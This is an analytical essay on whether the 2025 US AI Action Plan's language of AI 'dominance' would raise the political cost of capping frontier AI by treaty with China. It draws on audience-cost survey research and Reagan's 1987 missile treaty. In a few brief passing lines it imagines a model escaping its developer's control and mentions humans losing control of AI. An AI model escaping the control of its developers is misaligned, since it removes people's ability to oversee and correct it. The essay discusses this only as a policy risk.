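On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a document of about 25 pages headed "Winning the Race". It was the administration's fullest account of what winning the AI race would involve. The plan came from the holders of the three posts to which Trump's January order had assigned the task: Michael Kratsios, his science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser, who was also Secretary of State.

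The AI Action Plan contains more than 90 actions under three "pillars", according to a White House (2025) press release. The innovation pillar covers deregulation, research, open models that anyone can download, and wider use of AI in business and government. The infrastructure pillar covers permits for data centres and chip factories, a stronger electricity grid, and training for electricians and other workers. The diplomacy and security pillar covers selling American AI to allies, keeping advanced chips from adversaries, and testing frontier models for dangers to national security.

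Few of these actions would stop a president from signing a cap. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan, described them in Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan* as steps that agencies could take over the next one to three years using their existing funding and legal powers. The government could still train electricians, for example, even if no one were training larger models.

The language is harder to reconcile with a cap. The plan opens with a quotation from Trump, who calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He was referring to new technologies in general, with AI as his example. In a speech the same day, reported by VOV World (2025), he made it US policy "to do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence".

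Rubio said in the press release that "Winning the AI Race is non-negotiable", and Fox News reported that Kratsios also used the word "non-negotiable" on a call that day. Rubio's use of it would be awkward in talks with Beijing because the Secretary of State is the country's chief diplomat. Strictly, he ruled out only losing the race and left open what the United States might negotiate along the way, but few people would draw that distinction in an argument about a treaty.

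The next day the White House published praise for the plan from companies and trade groups. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, said the plan had a clear mission "to win the AI race". Some of the elites who could punish a president for capping frontier AI have therefore publicly supported that goal.

### What counts as winning

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio opened the plan by claiming that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards for AI and gain economic and military benefits. They added that America and its allies must win this race, just as America won the space race. Four months earlier, Trump (2025) had cited the Apollo programme's victory in the space race in *Letter to Michael Kratsios*.

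The introduction does not name the rival in the race. Ford took it to be China, which is reasonable because the plan names no other rival. The plan mentions China's fast-growing electricity grid, the censorship in Chinese models and the influence of Chinese companies on international standards.

They did not define "ecosystem" either, but they used several measures of success:

- having "the most powerful AI systems in the world";
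- leading the world in putting AI to use;
- making American chips, models and applications the "gold standard" worldwide;
- having allies build on American technology.

A country could have one of these without the others. It could have the best model while its rival sold cheaper ones to most of the world, or it could dominate the market with models slightly behind the best. Only the first of the four depends directly on the frontier. The officials also wrote that slow adoption, especially in large organisations, often holds AI back today more than a shortage of models does. A hospital that has not yet started using 2025 models would lose little from a cap on 2028 models.

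Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio set no finish line for the AI race. They described the United States as already the global leader in data centre construction, computing hardware and models. In the space race, President John F. Kennedy had set the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the 1960s, and the public could watch it happen on television. The AI plan gave voters no similar way to tell whether a president had won or lost the race.

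### Testing, security and foreign rules

The three officials took the risks of frontier AI more seriously than their slogans suggest. They acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes its behaviour hard to predict and limits its use where lives are at stake. They proposed a programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to study interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), methods of controlling AI, and resistance to deliberate attack.

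The AI Action Plan also warns that the most powerful models may soon create new security risks, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and nuclear weapons. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test frontier models for such dangers "in partnership with" their developers. The plan creates no power to demand access to a model, and under it no test result would oblige a company to stop training.

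The AI Action Plan was stricter about biology. It called for requiring every research institution with federal funding to buy synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. It wanted this requirement enforced rather than left to institutions' own assurances, and it proposed working with allies to get such screening adopted abroad. The administration was evidently willing to support binding rules, and to promote them internationally, when it had a specific danger in mind. A president who came to see the next generation of models as that kind of danger could cite this as a precedent.

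Some of the proposals for competing with China would also help enforce a cap. The officials wanted to explore using location checks on advanced chips to confirm that none were in "countries of concern", and they wanted more intelligence on foreign frontier projects. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would need both.

The AI Action Plan was much more critical of international bodies. It said that too many efforts at the United Nations, the G7, the OECD and elsewhere had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had been influenced by Chinese companies seeking to shape standards for surveillance. It called for American diplomats to push for rules that favour innovation and "counter authoritarian influence". On export controls, it sought arrangements among groups of allies so that Washington would not depend solely on large treaty bodies.

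The AI Action Plan neither proposes nor rules out a direct agreement with China. A two-country deal would avoid most of the plan's objections to large organisations, but it would mean writing the rules jointly with Beijing. A hostile senator would quickly ask how that counters authoritarian influence.

### Three agreements with China

Some caps would conflict with the plan's wording more than others. Suppose a single scale measured the capability of AI models, and the best American model scored 100 and the best Chinese model 80. (The numbers are made up, and no such scale exists.) Suppose also that China offers the United States a choice of three agreements, each with inspections good enough to catch cheating.

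| Agreement | Limit for the US | Limit for China | Does the US keep "the most powerful AI systems"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling that preserves the US lead | 120 | 96 | Yes |
| Equal ceiling | 120 | 120 | Until China catches up |
| Halt to stronger models | 100 | 80 | Yes |

The ceiling that preserves the American lead contradicts very little of the rhetoric of dominance. America would still have the best models, and China would have promised not to overtake them. That is about as close to "unchallenged" dominance as a treaty could get, but China has little reason to make that promise. Countries have occasionally accepted such terms. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain could each have. Many in Japan resented the ratio, and in 1934 the government gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

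With an equal ceiling, American companies would probably reach 120 first. Once Chinese companies got there too, the United States would no longer have more powerful systems than China, and its dominance would hardly be "unquestioned". It could still have the largest ecosystem, with more data centres and more foreign customers, and so win the race as the officials defined it in their opening paragraph. If the agreement limited compute but not capability or research, better American algorithms might also preserve some of the lead.

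A halt would hurt American companies most, but it fits the language about being first better than the equal ceiling does because it would preserve the American lead. It does conflict with the officials' calls to innovate faster than competitors and to remain "the leading pioneer" of breakthroughs. China might also refuse to stay at 80 and insist on catching up to 100 first, which would turn the halt into an equal ceiling at a lower level.

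All three agreements would bring inspectors into companies that the officials wanted to be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". A president who signed a cap could reply that the officials promised to dismantle "unnecessary" barriers, and would presumably think the cap necessary. The officials also wrote that AI was too important to smother in bureaucracy "at this early stage", which leaves room for more bureaucracy later. They accepted that states could pass "prudent" AI laws, a concession that was harder to find in Trump's December order.

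The dominance language probably adds most to the cost of an equal ceiling, while the policy cost is highest for a halt. Two wary rivals may find equal limits easier to agree on than unequal ones, so the 2025 rhetoric could push a president towards deals that China is less likely to accept, even if it does not rule out a cap altogether.

### The case for dominance

The officials' case starts with security. They expected AI to bring new military capabilities and argued that the United States must adopt it aggressively to remain the world's strongest military power. If China led instead, Americans could face cyberattacks and weapons they had no time to prepare for. Leading also gives the United States early warning of threats. Because American models are ahead, the officials wrote, the dangers found in them are likely to be a "preview" of what adversaries will soon possess.

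The officials' economic argument was that AI would bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once, with new drugs, materials and sources of energy. Most countries would benefit from these wherever they were invented, so this argument alone supports having AI more than dominating it. The argument about standards is stronger, because companies and governments that build on American chips and models are likely to keep buying them. The officials argued that if the United States refused to sell, its allies would turn to rivals and come to depend on them.

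Dominance would also let Washington set the terms. The officials hoped to turn the present lead into "an enduring global alliance" built on American technology. Rendall and colleagues discuss a version of this argument that ends in safety rules. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that with a healthy lead the United States could "cash in" part of it by slowing down to work on safety at the critical moment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. A president who accepted this argument could say that the United States had sought the lead in order to make a cap on frontier AI possible.

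Rendall and colleagues find the argument incomplete. It assumes that the United States could reach superintelligence without China attacking to prevent it, and could then either intimidate China into accepting American rules or disarm it at a tolerable cost. It also assumes that Washington would want a safety regime once it had won. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would have the goals its makers intended.

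The lead might not last long enough either. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri cites a popular chatbot ranking in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China at the time. Those figures are old by the standards of AI, and a chatbot ranking is a poor guide to who will build superintelligence. But if leads tend to be short, a president who wants to bargain from strength should start soon, while the United States is still ahead.

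### Does talk of a race rule out agreement?

Critics argue that the race language itself makes such a bargain harder. Writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2026, Xiao argued in *Beyond the AI Race* that politicians who describe AI as a contest find it difficult to cooperate "without appearing to concede advantage". In Xiao's view, they also come to see a rival's precautions as hostile moves, which reduces trust further.

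This is plausible, but Xiao offers no polls, votes or examples of a leader dropping a proposal for this reason. The effect would also be mostly a rise in P rather than an audience cost. Xiao's own historical examples suggest the opposite, since the United States and the Soviet Union set up hotlines and signed arms control agreements during the Cold War, when their leaders talked about rivalry constantly. Xiao recommends starting small, with exchanges on safety testing and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Little in the plan's wording would prevent either step, but neither would limit anyone's models.

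Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should win the race first and deal with safety afterwards. As evidence from American politics, he quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who argued that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" without European-style regulation, and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell, who said "we want to win against China". Google and Anthropic, like OpenAI, used similar language in their comments on the plan.

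These quotations show that politicians in both parties, and the companies, consider the race a useful argument. They do not show that it persuades voters, or that Cruz or Cantwell would punish a president for signing a cap. One episode that Abiri mentions suggests that the argument has limits even in Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters said it was needed to avoid losing an arms race to China, but it never became law. Members also had other reasons to vote for or against it, including the powers of the states.

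Abiri writes that Washington rejects an international pause or strict cap because it expects authoritarian rivals to ignore one. He cites a December 2024 Commerce Department press release announcing export controls on chips, which is weak evidence of why officials reject caps. Even if he is right, that reason is distrust of China rather than fear of criticism at home. He also attributes the weakness of existing agreements to great-power rivalry, and says the only binding commitment in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety was to meet again. But governments signed it more than a year before Trump made dominance official policy, so the language of 2025 cannot explain the declaration's weakness.

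Abiri describes a similar reluctance in Beijing, where officials treat AI as a contest among major powers and oppose any framework that might contain China's progress. China's leaders do not face competitive elections, so rivalry can apparently make a government wary of limits even without pressure from voters.

Rendall and colleagues focus mainly on relations between states. They argue that racing to superintelligence could end in defeat, war, or humans losing control of AI. Even if China is not racing now, they write, it may feel compelled to start if the race narrative takes hold. That could make China less willing to offer a cap or less likely to honour one, which would reduce G, the president's expected gain from signing, whatever Americans thought. Their evidence on domestic politics is lobbying by technology companies and statements by officials. They do mention that the administration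 has repeatedly loosened controls on chip sales to China, a sign that the rhetoric has not bound it very tightly.

All three works make a reasonable case that the race narrative is harmful. None compares how voters or legislators would judge the same agreement with and without talk of a race, a comparison needed to determine how much the talk hurts a president politically.

### Declaring victory

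A president can also get out of a race by announcing that it is over. The space race, the officials' own comparison, is an example. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite and put the first person into orbit, so the United States was losing by the early measures. Kennedy chose a more distant goal, the Moon, which the United States had a better chance of reaching first. After the 1969 landing, the government cancelled the last planned Apollo missions, and in 1975 American and Soviet crews docked their spacecraft in orbit.

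In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, two years before the first Moon landing, the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The treaty shows that a president can compete with a rival country and sign an agreement with it at the same time. It did not slow either side's Moon programme, so it is a better precedent for banning dangerous uses of AI than for capping development.

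Officials have already been flexible about what dominance means. Kratsios (2025), in *AI've Got a Plan*, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the Action Plan was a "giant leap" after the first steps Trump had taken for "American AI dominance" in 2018. Trump's first AI order, in 2019, aimed to protect a "leadership position". If Kratsios could relabel leadership as dominance, another official could call a cap that kept America ahead dominance too.

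A president who chose a finish line for AI on the day of signing a cap would invite the accusation of having moved it. Kennedy's successors could not be accused of this, because he had named the Moon as the goal eight years before the landing. Dominance is also harder to complete than a race. Trump called for the United States to "achieve and maintain" it, and maintaining it has no end point.

Rendall and colleagues record that in September 2026 Trump insisted the United States was "leading China, and all others" and would stay ahead. He could have signed a halt with China the next day without contradicting himself, because China would have been agreeing to stay behind. An agreement that set the same ceiling for both countries would have contradicted his claim once a Chinese company reached that ceiling.

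## Studies of leaders who go back on their word

Political scientists usually measure audience costs with survey experiments. They describe an imaginary crisis, randomly vary what the president said beforehand, and ask people whether they approve of how the president handled it. This randomization removes a distortion found in real crises, where leaders who foresee a backlash try to avoid it. Nearly all of these experiments concern military force, so they give only rough guidance about a president who promised AI dominance and then signed a cap on frontier AI.

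### The price of an empty threat

Tomz designed the experiment that most later studies copy. One country invades another. Some respondents read that the president said the United States would stay out, and others that the president threatened to send forces if the attack continued. The attack continues in both versions, and the president sends nobody. Since the United States does the same thing each time, any difference in approval should come from what the president said:

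audience cost = approval after staying out − approval after an empty threat

The empty threat reduced support for the president by 16 percentage points. When asked why they disapproved, 72 percent of respondents objected to the president "saying one thing and doing another". The penalty grew with escalation, which ranged in the experiment from a verbal threat to displays and limited uses of force. The AI pledge involved no show of force, so it would be near the bottom of that scale.

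A president should expect to lose fewer than 16 points of overall popularity. Respondents rated how a president handled one crisis, knowing nothing else about that president, while real voters also have views on prices, immigration and the president's party. Respondents also read about the threat and the retreat within a minute or so of each other. A cap on frontier AI could come years after the 2025 statements, and many voters would need an opponent to remind them of what was said.

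### Two kinds of broken promise

Leaders can also break their word by acting after promising not to. Woodrow Wilson campaigned on keeping the United States out of the First World War and then asked Congress to declare war. In *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested both kinds of reversal on 2,226 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They used Tomz's invasion story and divided respondents into six groups.

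| What the president said | What the president did | Reason for the change | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | | 51% |
| Would send forces | Sent forces | | 53% |
| Would send forces | Stayed out | None given | 29% |
| Would stay out | Sent forces | None given | 41% |
| Would send forces | Stayed out | New information | 65% |
| Would stay out | Sent forces | New information | 51% |

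The president lost 22 points (51 minus 29) for backing out of a threat, somewhat more than in Tomz's experiment, and 12 points (53 minus 41) for sending forces after promising to stay out. These estimates are rough because each group had about 370 people. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from 16 to 30 points for the first and from 4 to 19 for the second.

By capping frontier AI, the president would both back out of a promise to dominate and back into regulation after telling companies they would be free of it. Levy and colleagues suggest that people may punish an empty threat more because a threat specifies what will trigger the response, so the failure is easy to spot. People may hear a promise to stay out as meaning only "at this time". The dominance pledge has no trigger either, so the smaller penalty for breaking a promise to stay out is probably the better guide.

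Even 12 points may be too high, because the president used for comparison in these experiments had publicly promised to stay out and may have earned some credit for keeping the promise. For AI, the relevant comparison is with a president who never said anything about dominance. Levy and colleagues point out that people might react differently to a president who changed course after staying silent.

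In their figures, the two presidents who kept their word received 51 and 53 percent approval, so respondents as a whole barely cared whether the United States intervened. Once a president had threatened to send forces, backing down lowered approval from 53 percent to 29. About 2 of those 24 points were the policy cost (P), and 22 were the audience cost (A) of breaking the threat. The threat had a large effect on the decision partly because opinion on the policy was so evenly balanced. If voters leaned strongly for or against an AI cap, a 12-point penalty would be less likely to determine whether signing was popular.

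A president deciding whether to break a promise needs to know more than how much approval breaking it would lose, because keeping it can be unpopular too. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, criticised Tomz for showing that backing down reduced approval without comparing that loss with the loss from going to war. They ran two large experiments that measured approval at every outcome of a crisis, including war. The AI equivalent of the war outcome would be a president who keeps the pledge, refuses the cap, and then has to explain a disaster that a frontier model caused.

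### A good excuse

The 65 percent in the table is the most encouraging result for a president who wants to change course. Respondents in that group read that the president had threatened to send forces, then received new information suggesting that involvement was not in American interests, and that military experts agreed. They approved of the retreat more than other respondents approved of a president who had never made the threat. Levy and colleagues borrowed this part of the design from a 2012 experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, which found a difference in the same direction. There, 33 percent approved of a president who never got involved and 39 percent approved of one who backed down on new information, but the difference was not statistically significant.

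A president who signed a cap would almost certainly say that something had changed. Government testers might have found that a new model could help people make biological weapons, or a model might have escaped its developer's control. These results suggest that such an excuse could remove most or all of the audience cost.

The benefit would probably be smaller in practice. The comparison is uneven because the president who stayed out had no expert support. Respondents may have liked hearing that experts supported the decision, whether or not it broke a promise, in which case the 14-point bonus reflects the value of expert support as well as forgiveness. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues presented the new intelligence and the expert agreement separately. Each reduced the penalty, and the intelligence reduced it slightly more.

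The other reason is that nobody in the experiment disputed the excuse. In the debate over a cap, some AI companies would probably hire experts to argue that the danger was exaggerated, and senators could accuse the president of using secret intelligence as a pretext for a concession to China. A public demonstration of the danger would be harder to dismiss than a classified report.

An excuse helped less when the president had promised to stay out and then sent forces. It raised approval from 41 to 51 percent, about the same as for a president who had threatened to intervene and did so. The excuse may have helped less because respondents already assumed a president would go to war only after learning something new. They might also assume that a president who had praised American dominance for years would agree to limit it only after learning something new.

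### Dislike of the threat itself

Some people disapprove of an empty threat because they never wanted the president to make it. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, call this a belligerence cost and distinguish it from the inconsistency cost of saying one thing and doing another. The usual comparison, between a president who stays out and one who makes a threat and then backs down, combines the two. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 percent approve of a president who stays out, 45 percent approve of one who has just made a threat, and 34 percent approve once that president has backed down. Approval falls 16 points in total, 5 from making the threat and 11 from breaking it. In their own experiment, Kertzer and Brutger found that earlier studies may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency.

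The distinction matters for AI because the two costs fall at different times. Trump incurred any belligerence cost when he used the dominance language. Voters who dislike that language will hold it against him whether he later signs a cap or refuses one, so their disapproval gives him no reason to refuse. Signing might win some of them back. Only the inconsistency cost belongs in A, so a figure of 16 or 22 points from a standard experiment overstates the cost that should deter him from signing.

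Kertzer and Brutger also found that the political penalty varies considerably with a leader's constituency. Nomikos (2019) reports in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* that conservatives care more about inconsistency than liberals do. If a Republican president signs a cap, the people most likely to mind the broken promise are the president's own voters. A Democratic president who had made the same pledge would probably lose less support by abandoning it. These findings concern what voters value, but don't establish whether they trust a hawk more than a dove to make a deal with a rival. Ronald Reagan's arms control agreement with the Soviet Union helps to answer that question.

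### Competence

Voters who seem to be punishing inconsistency may instead be punishing failure. In *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019), Nomikos and Nicholas Sambanis argue that audiences mainly judge whether a leader is competent, meaning able to achieve the outcome they want or expect. When respondents read that a president threatened an invader and then did nothing, they may conclude that the president misjudged the crisis. In one of the experiments, perceived incompetence accounted for a 28 percent drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did.

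The two researchers tried to hold competence constant by telling respondents whether the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. The size of the audience cost depended on what the advisers had said. When respondents expected success, for example, they thought less of a president who stayed out, so backing down looked less bad by comparison.

One study ran the usual experiment with a foreign leader in place of the US president. Americans still disapproved of leaders who backed down, even though they had no obvious reason to defend another country's honour. Nomikos takes this as evidence against the theory that voters punish empty threats to protect the nation's reputation. People may simply dislike politicians who contradict themselves.

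A general dislike of contradiction could apply to any subject, including AI, though it would probably be mild, given how often politicians change their minds. If audience costs instead depended on national honour in a military crisis, they might not arise at all when a president drops a slogan about technology.

If competence matters most, the terms and timing of a cap should affect voters more than the pledge does. A president who broke the pledge by signing a cap while American models were ahead would look shrewd, especially if inspections caught a Chinese violation in the first year. The same decision would look like an admission of defeat if Chinese companies had already caught up. Nomikos applies similar reasoning to Iran, arguing that voters would hardly punish Trump for failing to carry out a threat to attack, since only 12 percent of Americans in one poll supported a pre-emptive attack.

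The evidence on competence is mixed. Levy and colleagues asked respondents about the president's competence, the effect on America's reputation, and whether other countries would believe future American promises. After an empty threat, unfavourable answers to all three questions rose by more than 30 points. After a broken promise to stay out, the share who thought the president incompetent rose by only 8 points, but the share who thought other countries would doubt future promises still rose by more than 30. This suggests that voters care about broken promises apart from competence, though the researchers urge caution because the questions overlap and respondents may understand them differently.

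A cap on frontier AI would damage the credibility of American promises less than either military reversal. A country facing invasion may rely on an American threat for its survival, but no ally's safety depended on the United States keeping its AI companies unrestricted. Investors who put money into data centres because they believed the president would have the most reason to feel misled.

### People who already have an opinion

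The respondents in these experiments had no stake in the imaginary invasion. Chaudoin (2012) considers people with a stake in a politician's decision, such as a worker who will lose her job if the politician lowers tariffs. She will judge the politician on the tariffs and hardly care whether the decision honours an earlier agreement. Chaudoin tested this idea in a survey experiment on trade, published in 2014 as *Promises or Policies?*. People with firm views on trade policy reacted mainly to the policy, and a broken agreement mattered more to people without firm views.

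Most of the elite audience for AI policy has firm views. A chip executive who stands to lose sales will oppose a cap whether or not Trump promised dominance, and a senator who thinks China always cheats will vote against it anyway. Their opposition adds to P. A researcher who fears superintelligence will welcome the cap and immediately forgive the contradiction.

Chaudoin's results suggest that the voters most likely to mind the broken pledge itself are those without a settled opinion on capping AI. They are also the least likely to know about the pledge. A sizable audience cost would therefore probably require opponents of the cap, who have their own reasons to dislike it, to tell everyone else that the president had broken a promise. These opponents would have plenty of quotations to use, but they would also have to persuade voters to care.

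### Is Trump an exception?

Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019) note that earlier research consistently showed that people of both parties disapprove of leaders who endanger the country's reputation for credibility and resolve. In *Is There a Trump Effect?*, they ask whether this holds for Trump, starting from his remark that he could shoot somebody on Fifth Avenue without losing voters. It might not, because American politics had become severely polarised and Trump was an unusual president who made some of his threats flippantly.

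Polarisation could reduce the political damage to Trump from signing a cap. His supporters might accept whatever he decides, and his opponents might already disapprove of him so strongly that breaking an AI pledge could not lose him their votes. That would leave the relatively few voters who could support either party to punish him. Republican legislators could be less forgiving than Republican voters, particularly late in a president's second term, when he has less power to reward or punish them.

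Trump also has a long record of making threats and dropping them. *Trade Rage*, an article on audience costs in trade policy, describes his tariff dispute with China. On 1 December 2018 he postponed a threatened tariff increase until at least March 2019, and in February he postponed it again without setting a new date. The article treats his persistent use of public economic threats as a puzzle for audience cost theory, which implies that a president should avoid threats he may not carry out.

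That puzzle has several possible explanations. Trump may have expected his supporters to forgive him, or thought that frightening China into concessions was worth some disapproval. He may also have calculated that postponing a tariff, which raises prices for American buyers, would please more people than it annoyed. A cap on AI offers voters no similar saving, so his easy delay of tariffs is only weak evidence that he could sign a cap without political damage.

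Voters who expect Trump to change his mind may be less tolerant of reversals by a successor who has a reputation for consistency, or who won a primary by promising to continue Trump's policies.

### What happened in real crises

Historical research gives lower estimates of audience costs than the experiments do. Snyder and Borghard attribute this partly to vague threats and partly to a public that cares more about the substance of policy than about consistency. The political scientist Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012) and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them.

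If these critics are right, a president who signed a cap would face an argument about the cap itself, and most voters without strong views on China would wait to see how the cap turned out.

Defenders of the theory reply that leaders foresee punishment, so historians will mostly find broken threats that leaders could break with little punishment. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* presents a model in which a country with higher audience costs is more likely to start a dispute, because its opponent expects it to stand firm and so is more likely to give way. High audience costs could therefore strongly influence events while leaving few broken threats to find.

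The reply assumes that leaders weigh the risk of having to back down before they speak. It is sound for military crises but helps less with AI. In January 2025 China was not offering Trump a cap on frontier AI, so he had little reason to consider how the word "dominance" would hurt him if it ever did. His readiness to use the word is therefore little evidence of how large the penalty would be. Foresight would matter later, if a president avoided talks with China because they might end in an agreement that contradicted the pledge.

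The experiments and the histories also measure different reversals. Survey respondents read about a president who makes a clear commitment and plainly breaks it, usually without the kind of excuse a real president would offer. But respondents in most of these studies never see an attack advertisement. The effect of the dominance pledge is probably closer to the historians' estimate than to 22 points, since the pledge is even vaguer than most military threats.

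### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have run an experiment on a president who promises AI dominance and then agrees to a cap. It would be fairly easy to design. Researchers would describe a verified agreement between the United States and China, and randomly vary whether the president had promised dominance and whether the president signed. They would need all four combinations. These approval figures are invented:

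| | Refuses the cap | Signs the cap |
|---|---|---|
| President had not mentioned dominance | 46% | 50% |
| President had promised dominance | 45% | 43% |

The first president, who made no pledge, would gain 4 points by signing, and the second, who made one, would lose 2, so the pledge would make signing 6 points less attractive. Comparing the two presidents only when both sign would give 7 points. That overstates the pledge's effect on signing by 1 point, because some people dislike the pledge itself and the second president would lose that point even by refusing to sign.

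The researchers would need about 2,200 people in each group, or nearly 9,000 altogether, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 6-point shift at the usual level of statistical significance. They would need about 35,000 altogether to detect a 3-point shift. A study the size of Levy's could easily miss an effect large enough to worry a president.

Most American participants would already have heard Trump talk about winning the AI race, so the researchers should describe an unnamed future president and state clearly what that president had said. They should also tell every group the same thing about what experts thought of the agreement. Otherwise, respondents might infer from the decision to sign that there was a hidden danger or that the president was incompetent, and the experiment would have the same flaw that Nomikos and Sambanis found in earlier ones.

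Several additions would be worth the extra cost:

- A version in which the president had promised "leadership" would show whether the change of wording between Trump's 2019 and 2025 orders matters to anyone.
- Some respondents could read the president's explanation, either that new models had proved dangerous or that the cap kept America ahead, followed by a senator's reply quoting the original pledge.
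- The researchers could vary which country proposed the cap, since voters may find a compromise easier to accept if their own president suggested it.
- They could present the pledge in one survey and the cap in another some weeks later, to see how much people remember.

Researchers should use a separate question to measure support for the cap itself. If reading the dominance pledge made people less willing to support any limit on AI, the language would have raised P. But one short survey passage is unlikely to reproduce the effect of hearing about a race for several years, so finding no effect would be weak evidence that the rhetoric doesn't persuade people.

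The same experiment would be harder to run on legislators, congressional staff and donors, who are few and busy, but it would be more informative about a treaty, which 34 senators can block. The researchers could ask participants how they would vote on the agreement and whether they would use the president's old promise against it.

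## Reagan and the 1987 missile treaty with the Soviet Union

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". In December 1987 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and the following May the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. The lopsided vote is evidence against the idea that harsh talk about a rival makes later agreements with it politically very difficult.

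His hard line was much older than the speech. In *To Agree or Not to Agree*, Goldfien (2025) traces it to Reagan's fight against communist influence in Hollywood and to the 1976 Republican primary, when he attacked President Gerald Ford for pursuing détente, the easing of tension with Moscow. As president, he also spent heavily on weapons. The defence budget peaked at $315 billion in 1985, according to *GOP*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times. In late 1983 the United States began placing new nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on limiting them.

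The INF Treaty abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, which made it hard to argue that Moscow had gained more from the deal.

### A pledge that Reagan kept

The treaty clashed with Reagan's tone, but it fulfilled one of his promises. In November 1981 he had offered to cancel the planned American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, an idea that became known as the "zero option". He mentioned the offer again in the "evil empire" speech, where he also attacked the popular campaign for a nuclear freeze, calling it "a very dangerous fraud". He had therefore opposed a freeze but supported eliminating the missiles on both sides, as the 1987 treaty required.

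Critics who wanted to accuse Reagan of inconsistency therefore had to rely on his tone. The audience cost, A, was probably small from the start, and the case is little help in estimating A for a president who breaks an explicit commitment.

Trump made no such offer in 2025. The January order, the Stargate event and the AI Action Plan included no proposal to limit American models if China limited its own. The closest thing is the plan's discussion of the dangers of biological and nuclear weapons. A president could describe a narrow agreement against those dangers as a continuation of the plan, but a general cap on frontier development has no similar precedent there. A halt to stronger models would be especially awkward to present in Reagan's terms because it would codify the status quo. At the signing, Reagan praised the INF Treaty because, unlike earlier treaties, "it didn't simply codify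 the status quo", as Gassert, Geiger and Wentker record in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*.

A president could still create a pledge of this kind by publicly offering China a cap on frontier AI, with terms that favour the United States. Few people would organise against an offer that Beijing seemed certain to refuse. If China accepted years later, signing would honour that offer, even though it would break the promise of AI dominance.

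### The revolt on the right

Some conservatives were furious about the treaty. Days before the signing, Howard Phillips of the Conservative Caucus, a lobbying group, called Reagan "a useful idiot for Soviet propaganda", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Hit Reagan on Treaty*. He and Richard Viguerie, a conservative fundraiser, launched an Anti-Appeasement Alliance with about 25 charter members. Right-wing groups sent 300,000 letters and 5,000 cassettes of a former NATO commander's speech against the treaty, according to the Institute for Faith and Freedom's *Twenty Years Ago*. Their newspaper advertisements compared Reagan to Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who made concessions to Hitler in 1938.

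Viguerie's complaint came closest to an audience cost. He said that Reagan had "changed sides" and was now allied with "the liberals, the Democrats and the Soviets". But the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Sparks Disagreement* pointed out that the loudest critics had never been Reagan's most loyal supporters. Viguerie had backed two other candidates for the 1980 nomination, and Phillips had attacked Reagan for years. Both would probably have opposed any treaty with Moscow, so most of their anger belongs in P, the political cost of the policy itself.

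Reagan said in a television interview that the treaty's opponents were ignorant of its advances in verification, and that some of them had accepted, deep down, that war was inevitable. The remarks annoyed people whose votes he needed. Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, challenged him about them at the White House. Dole was running for president and had not yet taken a position on the treaty. Of the six Republican candidates, only Vice President George H. W. Bush fully supported it.

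Republican voters were much friendlier to the treaty. Linda DiVall, a Republican pollster, told the Los Angeles Times that even self-described conservative Republicans mostly backed it (*Summit Transforms Focus of Candidates on Defense*). Dole soon came out in favour. According to the opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, he and Bush together then had the support of roughly 65 to 75 percent of Republican voters, while the four candidates who opposed the treaty had about 20 percent. People choose candidates for many reasons, so these figures are only a rough guide to what voters thought of the treaty.

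After Gorbachev visited Washington to sign the treaty, Reagan's popularity reached its highest level since the Iran-Contra scandal broke 13 months earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll*. Nearly one in four Republicans and independents said they would vote for a Democrat for president if conservative senators blocked the treaty. People are poor judges of what would change their vote, but opposing the treaty evidently carried a political risk, as signing it did. The poll also found that Americans now viewed the Soviets more favourably, though they were not "starry-eyed" about better relations. Reagan's phrase had not permanently fixed public opinion, so the effect of years of talk about an AI race might also fade if China's behaviour changed.

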